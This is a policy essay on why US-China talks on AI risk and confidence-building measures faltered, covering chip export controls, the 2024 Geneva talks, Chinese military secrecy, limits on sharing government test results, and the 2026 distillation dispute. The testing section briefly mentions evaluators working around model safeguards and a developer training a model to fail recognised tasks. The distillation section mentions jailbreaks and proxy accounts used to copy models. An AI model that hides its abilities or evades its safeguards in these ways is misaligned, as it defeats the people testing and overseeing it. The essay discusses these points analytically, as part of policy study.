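Controls on semiconductor exports to China began under President Trump in 2020, and the Biden administration expanded them four times, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The most important expansion came in 2022, when American officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, Nvidia's newest AI processor, and while China could still make few advanced chips of its own. That August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded by sending almost two hundred aircraft towards the island and firing missiles into the sea around it. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a former official recalls that this reaction created an "enabling environment" for controls already in preparation. The same month, the administration privately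 told Nvidia that it would need licences to export the H100 and an older chip to China, and it issued the broad rules in October.

The officials behind the chip controls had a military purpose. Alan Estevez, who ran the controls at the Commerce Department, expected AI to drive future military operations and wanted the United States to keep its advantage. "We never put U.S. forces into a fair fight", he says in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. Confidence-building measures help when one side wrongly fears the other, as when a neighbour mistakes an exercise for an invasion. But Beijing was largely correct to believe that Washington wanted to hold back Chinese AI, at least for military uses, so more information would have confirmed that belief.

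The controls gave Chinese diplomats a complaint they could raise before anything else, and a reason to suspect that American safety proposals served the same purpose as the controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese tended to regard any American initiative that involved restricting a capability "as being a trap". Lucero found a similar suspicion among Chinese experts on AI governance, many of whom thought the Americans wanted to lock China into second place. To them the risks of AI seemed distant, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies.

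The suspicion persisted in 2026. In September, The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. In July, Xi had called for AI to remain under human control and, in the same statement, objected to "overstretching the national security concept".

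### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Biden and Xi authorised the talks in November 2023 at Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed a hotline for AI emergencies. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) lists the AI dialogue as one of the summit's three major agreements, along with renewed military contacts and action against Chinese exports of fentanyl ingredients. On AI, though, the leaders had agreed only to talk. Five months later nobody had settled what the talks were for, as CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) noted.

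Before the talks began, the Americans ruled out bargaining over China's main concern. An official told reporters that American policies to protect technology were not up for negotiation, while the Americans planned to raise the security risks of China's own use of AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). Reuters had also just reported that the administration was considering limits on China's access to the most advanced AI models.

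The Japan Times (2024) reported that the two delegations, each with about nine officials, talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May. Center and Tarun Chhabra, a technology official at the National Security Council, led the American side. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) also lists officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials responsible for science, industry, economic planning and internet regulation, as well as officials from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

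The public statements were polite apart from the two sides' complaints about misuse and restrictions. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said it wanted to keep lines of communication open. According to a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese ministry wanted the United Nations to lead on global AI governance and reaffirmed what the two presidents had agreed. Neither government announced a second meeting.

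Participants were blunter two years later. Four of them told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese treated their concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Center told NPR that the Chinese had been courteous but had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

Other analysts blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe the same mismatch. The official lists suggest the mismatch was milder, since China also sent people from its science and industry ministries. The difference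 was clearer between the delegations' leaders. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology, while Yang specialised in relations with the United States. Lucero argues that Beijing saw the meeting as being about those relations first and AI second, which is presumably why it chose Yang.

These accounts deserve some skepticism, because the participants who gave their names are American and people who worked on a failed negotiation have a motive to blame the other side. But the Chinese statement of 2024 confirms the protest over American restrictions, and *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese scholars who blamed American strategic competition for obstructing cooperation. Both sides therefore agree that the Chinese delegates raised the restrictions, but disagree about whether this was a sincere grievance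 or a way of avoiding the subject.

Sullivan thought that Chinese leaders were less absorbed by AGI than Americans were and found the talk of extreme risks "a bit abstract". If so, they might have had little to say about runaway AI even without chip controls. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts that the Chinese were so uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries, collected in April 2024, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. So there was some common ground a month before the Geneva talks, though policy documents may not reflect what diplomats are instructed to discuss.

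### Chips as something to trade

Under a proposed "chips for safety" deal, Washington would relax its chip controls in return for Beijing's promise of stronger safety measures. The Americans rejected this in 2024, according to Singer, who advised them to reject it again in 2026. A government that considers advanced chips decisive cannot easily trade them for promises it has trouble checking. Washington also thought earlier bargains with China had gone badly. The Los Angeles Times mentions China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's talks on cyber security, which Washington came to believe had put American companies at a disadvantage.

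MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls out of safety talks. They cite Chris McGuire, a former official who wants tighter controls and sees no conflict between them and cooperation on safety. But this separation would favor the United States. If China agreed to leave chips off the agenda, it would accept the controls for the time being and spend the meeting on the problems that worried the Americans most. China refused to separate the issues in Geneva, as Lucero notes, and it had little reason to separate them unless it also feared the risks of AI.

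The dispute continued into 2026. A House committee advanced a set of export control bills in April, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The writer Sebastian Mallaby, however, argued in an interview with The Wire China that the controls had failed and that Washington and Beijing should negotiate on AI safety as the United States and the Soviet Union had on nuclear weapons. Washington tightened the controls again that November, hours before Trump left for a summit in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

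### The Cold War objection

As Mallaby's comparison suggests, the main difficulty with the rivalry explanation is that states design CBMs for rivals, because friends need them less. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, while American troops were fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam, and joined the Stockholm agreement in 1986, while Soviet troops occupied Afghanistan. Siddiqui and colleagues add that the two powers worked together on nuclear safety to prevent accidental detonations. The rivalry continued throughout, although "the height of hostility" slightly exaggerates, since some of these agreements came during a thaw.

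The objection also weakens the two supporting arguments. Securitization alone cannot rule out CBMs, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to them for nuclear weapons, which mattered to national survival at least as much as any other technology. Export controls cannot rule them out either. The Soviet Union signed CBMs even though the United States and its allies, for most of the Cold War, restricted sales of advanced technology, including computers, to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom.

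Defenders of the rivalry explanation reply that AI differs from nuclear weapons in two respects. First, AI is a commercial, general-purpose technology, so information about it has uses far beyond the danger under discussion. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) puts the AI market in 2022 at about 104 billion dollars in the United States and 40 billion in China. Warheads had no such market, and advance notice of a tank exercise has no commercial value. Second, the leader in AI may expect a decisive gain. By the time of most Cold War agreements, each superpower could destroy the other whatever its rival built next, and neither expected to win the arms race outright.

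A simple comparison shows what the expectation of a decisive gain does. A government benefits from a disclosure if

ΔP × L > ΔQ × V,

where ΔP is the reduction in the probability of a disaster, L is the loss that the disaster would cause, ΔQ is the reduction in the government's probability of winning the race and V is the value of winning. Suppose that a government values winning a hundred times as much as avoiding the disaster. A measure that made the disaster ten percentage points less likely would then not be worth even a tenth of a percentage point off the chance of winning. This is how the belief in a winner-takes-all race can defeat a sensible safety measure without anyone being indifferent to safety.

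The comparison also shows that the reply fails when a measure gives away nothing that helps the rival compete, because ΔQ is then close to zero and the value of victory no longer matters. A hotline is such a measure, and some exchanges about testing probably are too. Singer, for example, would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams but not the methods they use to extract sensitive data from models. A race for a decisive prize might even increase the need for a hotline, because L increases along with V. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state falling behind could see its rival's approaching victory as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking first. A leading state that expects to win everything should therefore want a way to tell a frightened rival that an alarming event it has detected is an accident.

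The reply also depends on particular people holding the winner-takes-all belief. According to Mehta, many American policymakers did. Scott Kennedy, a specialist on the Chinese economy at Mehta's institution, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "multiple races", mostly to apply AI across industry. If he is right, this belief explains American reluctance much better than Chinese reluctance. Yet in Geneva the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese changed the subject. The talks therefore support the chip dispute as an explanation more than the winner-takes-all belief, although the two are usually cited together as "rivalry".

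CoCom is weaker evidence against the chip argument than it first appears. The Soviet Union already had a nuclear arsenal when it signed these agreements, and an embargo on computers could not take it away. The chip controls, by contrast, restrict the capability that the safety talks concern, while China is still trying to catch up. Chinese officials therefore had more reason than Soviet officials to suspect that the talks and the embargo were parts of one plan.

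The other Woodside agreements are a more recent comparison, involving the same two leaders and the same rivalry. By May 2024 the two countries' top generals had spoken by telephone, lower-ranking officers had met at the Pentagon and talks on fentanyl were under way. Lucero wrote later that year that cooperation on fentanyl had begun to produce results. General hostility did not prevent practical contact, so the obstacle must have been more specific to AI, and the chip controls are the obvious candidate. The comparison is imperfect because the AI officials had to create a new channel, while the generals were reopening old ones.

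Biden and Xi then agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, while the chip controls were still in force. The agreement revealed nothing about either country's models, and both sides already favoured the policy, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, so neither the AI race nor the chip controls prevented it.

The reply to the Cold War objection therefore works for measures that would reveal what a country's models can do, such as a full exchange of evaluations, but not for a hotline. Rivalry can explain the lack of a hotline only through the chip dispute. Chinese officials may have held back on a hotline, which Xi had seemed to want, because it would have eased the Americans' worry but not their own. That explanation is plausible for 2024 but weak for the following year. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found them not "particularly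 interested", which was an American choice that had little to do with Chinese complaints about chips.

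## China's distrust of military transparency

Chinese officers and diplomats were reluctant to discuss their armed forces with Americans long before the United States restricted AI chip sales to China. Many of the measures proposed for AI require some military transparency, which means disclosing forces, doctrine, exercises or systems to other states. Chinese officials and scholars have given at least four reasons for objecting to such disclosure, and each rules out different measures. If Beijing instead objected to all disclosure, it would have rejected these measures even without a technology race.

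### The case as Chinese officials and scholars make it

The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) sets out the Chinese government's position. The government accepts transparency about nuclear weapons if each state undertakes it voluntarily and takes its own security into account. It considers openness about intentions and policies the most useful kind at present, and its main example is China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China does not publish the number of its warheads.

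One reason a country may keep its military numbers secret is that it is weaker than its rivals. Beijing Review (2012), a state-run English-language magazine, argued that showing military forces helps a strong country deter others but exposes a weaker country's limited resources to attack. In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, reasoned similarly. He said America's "hostile policies" obliged China to keep some ambiguity about its arsenal, Lo reported in the South China Morning Post.

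Suppose a country has 200 missiles and an attacker can destroy nine out of ten of those it can find. If the attacker knows where all 200 are, 20 survive to retaliate. If it knows where only half are, 110 survive. A country with 4,000 missiles would still have 400 left after the same attack even if it had published every location, so openness is less risky for it.

Another argument is that political trust has to come before technical measures. Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar, thinks China and the United States are in a security dilemma over AI. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, calls rebuilding basic mutual trust "the only viable path forward" for confidence-building measures. This seems circular, since the measures are supposed to create trust, but Xiao asks for only a little trust at the start, enough for exchanges on less sensitive subjects such as safety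 principles. The white paper is harsher, and condemns any country that creates crises while calling for others to reduce nuclear risks as hypocritical.

Chinese officers also object that safety rules for close encounters help the Americans to operate near China. Zhou Bo is a retired senior colonel who took part in military talks with the United States. According to Zhou (2021), in *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, the Americans wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft could avoid dangerous encounters, and the Chinese replied that encounters in Chinese waters should stop. He sums up the Chinese answer as "You are safest when you stay away." Zhou (2023), in *China has exercised maximum restraint on South China Sea*, adds that for decades the Americans have used "safety" to mean the safety of their crews, ships and aircraft, while the Chinese have used it to mean the security of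 their sovereignty and interests.

Chinese experts told the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, that they feared very clear rules would make American crews less restrained (*Risky Competition*, 2022). They also thought the existing rules protected American operations near China but did less for the Chinese navy, which rarely operates near the United States. Suppose a new rule halves the chance of a collision on each patrol, and the United States doubles its patrols because they are less risky. The expected number of collisions stays the same, but China has twice as many American patrols off its coast.

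The fourth argument is about who writes the rules. The white paper proposes that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, outer space and cyberspace, with a larger voice for developing countries. It rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" codes of conduct written by blocs of countries. The passage names no particular code, but its objection would fairly explain why Beijing would stay out of the Political Declaration, which Washington drafted and promoted outside the UN. A government that joins someone else's text late can usually only accept or refuse it, whereas China can block wording it dislikes in a UN forum that works by consensus.

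None of these arguments is against confidence-building measures in general. Zhou ended his 2021 essay by calling for a long list of them, and he wanted the two countries to discuss military AI while it was still new. But he and Xiao both work at a Tsinghua centre that often publishes for foreign readers, and they may well be more supportive of such measures than the serving officers who would have to carry them out.

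### Cancelled talks and unanswered calls

The most direct evidence about AI comes from Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he revealed that the Pentagon had twice asked the Chinese military to discuss the risks of AI during his time there. Both times the Chinese military refused to allow the subject on the agenda. Chinese diplomats and scholars were calling for international talks on military AI in the same years, so at least some people in Beijing thought the subject important.

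Allen offers a less flattering explanation than fear of exposure. He says China had little to gain by attending a dialogue, because the United States already published a good deal about how it made its military AI safe and China already earned praise by calling for talks. His account is first-hand but comes from only one side, and China's refusals fit either motive. The United States could try to distinguish the two by withholding its information until China offered some in return. If China had refused because it was already getting information without giving any, it might then bargain, but if it feared exposure, it would probably still refuse.

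China has also broken off existing talks. On 5 August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the foreign ministry announced eight measures against the United States. Three of them cancelled military dialogues, including the meetings on safety at sea (discussed in Zhou, *After the ‘three cancellations’ of the China-US military dialogue*). China kept refusing American requests to reopen military channels well into 2023. That July, Jake Sullivan said China seemed to think the relationship would be safer "unbuckled" and without guardrails, according to The Diplomat (2023). This was Sullivan's version of China's objection about close encounters, which is that danger keeps the Americans careful.

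Chinese and American officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) took the meeting as a sign that Beijing had relaxed its stance. But China suspended the talks in July 2024, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan.

These suspensions are weak evidence that China fears disclosure. China stopped the talks over Taiwan, whereas a government mainly worried about its secrets would have avoided them altogether or stopped them when the questions became intrusive. Crisis Group quotes one scholar who calls such cancellations a "low-cost but highly indicative policy tool". They fit the argument that politics comes first much better than the argument about weakness. Suspensions like these would still make an AI measure less useful, because the two sides most need a channel during a dispute.

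Chinese leaders and officials have delayed taking American calls during crises, or declined them, even though the two countries' presidents have had a hotline since 1998. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin took a week to accept President Clinton's call. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, killing the Chinese pilot. Calls from the American embassy went largely unanswered for twelve hours, and the officials who did answer had no information to give. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon.

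Fear of transparency can hardly explain why Chinese officials leave calls unanswered, since answering a telephone reveals no military secrets. Crisis Group offers two more likely reasons. Chinese officials cannot say anything of substance until the top leadership has decided on a position, and they may think that the side that calls first accepts the blame. Even the telephone link between the defence ministries, set up in 2008, required 48 hours' notice of a call. In 2021, however, it was the Pentagon that delayed contact between the two defence chiefs, by insisting on speaking to a general who ranked above the Chinese minister.

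People can leave out important information without meaning to hide it. In a 2020 simulation, American and Chinese experts acted out a crisis in which Chinese forces had accidentally shot down an American reconnaissance plane. Only the Chinese team knew it was an accident. They did not mention this in the first call because they assumed the Americans already knew, while the Americans wondered whether the missing details meant China had fired on purpose. The Chinese team explained once the Americans asked directly. An accident involving AI could easily cause the same kind of misunderstanding, since outsiders would find it even harder to tell a malfunction from an order.

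The link between the ministries worked well in the autumn of 2020. Rumours had spread in Beijing that President Trump would attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea to help his re-election. American defence officials used the link to say that no attack was coming, and their Chinese counterparts called the information extremely important. The ministries held seven high-level calls that year, up from two in 2017. Beijing evidently valued the link when it brought reassurance. But according to War on the Rocks, an American publication on military affairs, China regards negotiating such channels as useful diplomacy and doubts the value of rapid communication in a crisis. China may therefore agree to a hotline and still not answer it.

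### The agreements China signed

China accepted some military transparency in agreements with its neighbours in the 1990s, which suggests that secrecy is not a fixed principle for it. In 1993 China and India agreed to keep the peace along their disputed border, and in 1996 they added limits on large exercises nearby and advance notice of smaller ones. Also in 1996, China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed to exchange information about forces and exercises within 100 kilometres of their common borders. Under these agreements, governments told one another about specific troops in specific places, which is more than any text on military AI requires.

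The border agreements are more consistent with the Chinese arguments than they first appear. China was much stronger than its Central Asian neighbours and at least as strong as India, so it had less to fear from showing its forces. The troops on both sides were guarding their own frontiers, and rules that made this safer did not make it easier for a distant navy to operate near China. Only the preference for the UN would have counted against signing, and China signed despite it.

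The agreements did not prevent Indian and Chinese soldiers from fighting in the Galwan valley in June 2020, when at least 24 of them died. But the 1996 agreement forbade firing near the line, which may be part of why the soldiers fought mostly with stones and clubs.

China also has an agreement with Russia to give notice of ballistic missile and space rocket launches. The white paper describes this as a confidence-building measure and adds that China warned "relevant countries" before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The same passage lists no such standing arrangement with the United States.

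Chemical weapons are an even clearer exception. According to the white paper, China had received 701 visits from international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member, and 508 of them were to civilian industrial plants. The Convention places the same obligations on all its members, and an international organisation carries out the inspections. Under these conditions, China accepts inspections of its factories, which are much more intrusive than a questionnaire about how an army tests its software.

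China's agreements with the United States are the hardest to reconcile with this explanation, because China was the weaker side and American forces were operating close to its coast. In 1998 the two defence ministries agreed to hold regular consultations on safety at sea. In 2014 they signed two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and the other on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Crisis Group reports that some experts think these arrangements helped make encounters more professional.

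They also left China considerable freedom. The rules of behaviour are not binding and do not define a safe distance. Under an annex on aircraft, crews are to follow international procedures only as far as their mission allows. The yearly consultations often turned into arguments about whether China could use them to protest against the American presence, and a dispute over the agenda prevented the meeting planned for December 2020. Afterwards an American admiral accused China of not honouring its agreements, while a Chinese analyst complained that the Americans had refused every Chinese request.

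An American study from the National Defense University attributes dangerous encounters to China's motives for breaking the rules selectively, rather than to a lack of rules. SCSPI, a Chinese research group, maintains in *The Real Risks of Military Encounters Between China and the U.S* that the Chinese military usually just follows and monitors American forces and responds more forcefully only in four kinds of encounter. The two accounts disagree about whether China's conduct is justified, but both describe a government that chooses when to resist. China joined the arrangements with the United States to avoid a war and used its discretion under them to keep some pressure on the American patrols.

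If China is secretive because it is weak, it should become less so as it grows stronger. Semafor cites a projection that China will have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, suggests that China may be more open to voluntary risk reduction now that it is surer its arsenal would survive an attack. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, expects China to give limited notice of its activities while keeping its capabilities strictly secret. China's notice of its 2024 missile test fits both views, because China disclosed when a missile would fly but not how many it had.

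### A trap, or a different estimate of the risk?

Sullivan said that Beijing tended to see American proposals for restraint as a trap and that it found talk of losing control of AI abstract. Only the first of these is a form of distrust. A government that finds a danger abstract may see no reason to act on it, even if it completely trusts whoever proposes acting.

Four months before he made these remarks, Sullivan stressed the distrust in an essay, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He called the Chinese "inherently sceptical of US risk-reduction proposals" and recalled that the short statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. But he also mentioned that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China had to differ publicly from a partner to agree to it. Part of the delay may therefore have had nothing to do with what China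 thought of the United States.

The suspicion is based on a view of American behaviour described in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, in which Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. On this view, an American offer to talk about safety is a sign that China is catching up. But the feared trap is a limit on what China may build, so the suspicion counts against a confidence-building measure only if Beijing expects limits to follow. A list of telephone numbers would not raise that fear, but shared tests for dangerous abilities might, because a government could later propose banning any model that failed them.

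China has refused to limit its nuclear arsenal, but it has signed several agreements that require only notice, information or consultation. Most of the measures proposed for AI also require only these things. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes China's position look more uniform than it is by linking the country's conduct at the 2024 Geneva talks to its long refusal to accept substantive arms control.

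The remark about abstraction describes a different estimate of the risk. If Chinese officials thought runaway AI was very unlikely, they would see almost no benefit in a disclosure about it, and even a small drawback would deter them, whether or not they had any special dislike of transparency.

American officials may have understated how much the Chinese worried about the danger. A visitor to China told The Wire China that his friends in the Biden administration had said the Chinese did not care about AI safety. Their theory was that the Chinese had no memory of anything like the Cuban missile crisis, associated catastrophe with political mistakes, and credited technology with their economic success. The visitor found that people in China did care, though he admitted he had not surveyed all the relevant officials. The theory would also suit the people who had imposed the chip controls, because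 it implied that the controls had not prevented any cooperation.

The two attitudes can be partly told apart, because officials who dislike disclosure should refuse to share information on any subject, while officials who doubt one danger should still be willing to discuss others. On the civilian side, the evidence favours doubt about the danger. China agreed to the nuclear statement even though it found runaway AI abstract, and Sullivan writes that the Geneva talks identified areas of risk for further work. Chinese interest then grew in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, to a restricted group. The Los Angeles Times reported shared alarm about it in both capitals. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, records that Trump and Xi agreed in May to start an official dialogue on AI. Agreement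 on the incident channel followed in late September, after her essay had appeared. Nothing suggests that the Chinese armed forces became more open in those months, so Chinese officials had probably come to see the danger as real.

Chinese scholars' proposals from the same period fit this reading. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, suggested detailed frameworks for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command because he thought a total ban was unrealistic. He also listed loss of control over AI agents among cross-border risks. Xiao recommended starting with designated contact points for AI emergencies. He had already argued in an undated essay, *Beyond the AI Race*, for taking small practical steps without waiting for trust to return.

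Doubt about the danger does not explain the Chinese military's refusals well. Chinese officials had already publicly called for talks on military AI when the armed forces refused the Pentagon's requests, so their government can't have considered the whole subject far-fetched. Allen adds that the Chinese armed forces belong to the Communist Party and that the foreign ministry cannot easily speak for them. The diplomats may therefore have favoured talks that the officers, who had stronger reasons for secrecy, did not want.

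### Where the distrust matters

Distrust of transparency best explains why China would not exchange information about how its armed forces test AI or what its military systems can do. Test results that showed where a targeting system fails would help an enemy defeat it. The United States would face the same risk, but China, as the weaker side, has fewer other forces to rely on. Joint red teaming of military models would reveal even more, because the other side's experts would find the faults themselves.

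The objection about close encounters applies to the agreement on autonomous incidents that Horowitz and Scharre proposed. The agreement would set rules for drones in disputed areas, and most of the American drones it covered would be flying near China. A Chinese officer could reject it in almost the same words Zhou used with the Americans. China's preference for the UN, by contrast, explains why it did not join the Political Declaration, but it has not always kept China from accepting rules made elsewhere, since China endorsed the first REAIM text in The Hague.

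The explanation does not work for system cards and other civilian disclosures. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so foreigners can run and test the models directly. The Chinese government allows this, so it has no general objection to foreigners learning about Chinese AI. It also already requires labels on AI-made content, which reveal nothing about military strength.

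The distrust also does not explain the lack of an AI hotline before September 2026, because each side decides during a call what to reveal. In 1955 the Soviet Union, then much weaker than the United States in nuclear arms, rejected President Eisenhower's proposal that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air, and called it a cover for spying. But it accepted a hotline in 1963, when the American arsenal was still several times larger. This early history does not support Zhou's 2023 argument that the Americans and the Soviets could talk because their forces were roughly equal.

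China had likewise accepted hotlines to the American president and the Pentagon while it was far weaker than the United States. When reporters asked in 2021 about American interest in more hotlines, its foreign ministry replied that hotlines already existed. Beijing may simply have seen little use for another one. Its distrust is more likely to affect how an AI hotline works than whether China accepts one. Officials who must wait for the leadership to decide could again leave a caller without an answer for hours, and an AI incident might be over by then.

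## Secrecy about test results and the limits of government power over developers

An exchange of test results, unlike a hotline, requires a government to have the results and be willing to share them. American officials had reasons to keep such results from China even when no military system was involved, and many of the results belonged to companies that had no legal duty to disclose them. The two problems are linked, because a company that expects its government to pass results abroad will be less willing to let that government test its models.

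### What a rival learns from a test

Suppose a government institute tests how well a new model can break into computer networks. It gives the model ten tries at each of 100 practice tasks, and the model solves 80. The best earlier model solved 50. The institute then considers sending its findings to a rival government.

The rival would learn from the score alone how capable the other country's best models are, perhaps months before the company released this one. It could respond by repairing its own networks, but it could also spend more on its own hacking models or try to steal the company's model, now that it knew the model was worth stealing.

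The tasks would reveal more, because any based on weaknesses in real software would partly be a guide to an attack. A rival could also train its own models on the tasks, which would invalidate the test. Suppose 60 of the 100 tasks leak and a model memorises their solutions. If the model can solve only 30 per cent of unfamiliar tasks, it will solve about 12 of the other 40 and score 72, so the institute would mistake a mediocre model for a dangerous one. A developer that wanted to hide a model's abilities could train it to fail the tasks it recognised.

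The method may be the most sensitive part, because someone who wanted to misuse the model could follow the same steps to get the most out of it. Testers write suitable prompts, connect the model to hacking tools and work around the safeguards that make it refuse. Without the method, though, the score is hard to interpret. Suppose a model solves each of 100 tasks in 15 per cent of its attempts. With ten independent attempts at each task, it would solve about 80 of them (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80). A rival who saw only "80 out of 100" could not tell this model from a much stronger one that solves 80 tasks at the first attempt.

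The institute could avoid these risks by sending only its conclusion, for example that the model is dangerous but the company has it under control. However, a government whose companies had poor control over their models would want to send the same message. The effect on the rival's beliefs is

O₁ = O₀ × P(message | good control) / P(message | poor control),

where O₀ is the odds the rival gave to good control before the message and O₁ is the odds afterwards. If governments would send the message equally often in both cases, the fraction equals 1 and the rival has learned nothing.

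A rival can check claims about a released model by opening an account and testing it, but the institutes' most important results concern models that outsiders cannot test. In May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave the center versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

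Shoker and colleagues argued in 2024 that evaluations reveal little about how a model was built. That addresses the fear of copying, but in the hacking example a government might want to hide the ability itself. The researchers conceded that even allies sometimes hesitate to exchange information that may expose the design of a military capability. They also thought governments could exchange their red teams' prompts only later, once there was enough trust between them, which suggests that the researchers considered the method more sensitive than the results.

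Governments can exchange less than this. The 2023 workshop proceedings by Shoker and colleagues suggest that states describe their procedures, such as the minimum standards a system must meet, or just name the officials who approve risky systems. Before talks with China in November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent similarly expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments give away little by sharing general advice about testing, but neither side learns from it whether a particular model is dangerous.

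Governments did make some test results public. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint findings on models they had tested before release, including how well the models could hack, and Chinese officials could read them. The need for secrecy is therefore a good reason to withhold tasks, methods and early results on the most capable models, but a weak reason to withhold a summary.

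### Trade secrets and classified findings

An American official who favored an exchange would also have needed permission to send the results. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year. Detailed test results could well count as trade secrets, since competitors could learn from them where a product is weak.

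Some results may also be classified. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part. If a finding draws on what the intelligence agencies know about attacks on real networks, they will probably classify it, and an official who gave it to China without authorization would commit a serious crime.

Under these rules, a company can still agree to disclosure, and a government can still declassify its own information, as the Kennedy administration did when it showed the UN Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. But someone senior has to want disclosure enough to overrule the officials who object, and those officials gained a new argument in the spring of 2026.

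### The charge of copying by distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the replies and trains a smaller model to answer in the same way. The developer does not need the strong model's weights. Eadicicco (2026), in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*, explains that the technique is common and often legitimate, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

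On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told federal agencies in a memo that foreign groups based mainly in China were doing this on an industrial scale. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Asia Times, which quotes the memo. They also used jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, to expose proprietary information. Kratsios acknowledged that the copies did not perform as well as the originals, but warned that the copiers could remove safeguards.

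The companies had made similar accusations earlier. Anthropic blamed three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, for 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, as The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reports. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek. Both companies compete with the firms they accused, so they had a commercial interest in accusing them. The Los Angeles Times noted that the memo did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the copying.

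Several American agencies issued a joint advisory on distillation in September, and China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. Its spokesperson said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the April memo as part of a new round of technology controls. Chinese officials could therefore add the distillation allegations to their complaint about chips.

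The charge made it harder for American officials to defend sending China anything detailed about a model. If the institute in the example included a record of how the model had solved each task, the rival could train its own model on those records, as a distiller trains on collected answers. But the technical risk was small, because a hundred records would add very little to 16 million exchanges, and a summary score would add nothing.

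The political effect was probably larger. The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill authorising sanctions for model theft, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In June Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports. After that, an official who proposed sending Beijing detailed test results would have seemed to be working against the order.

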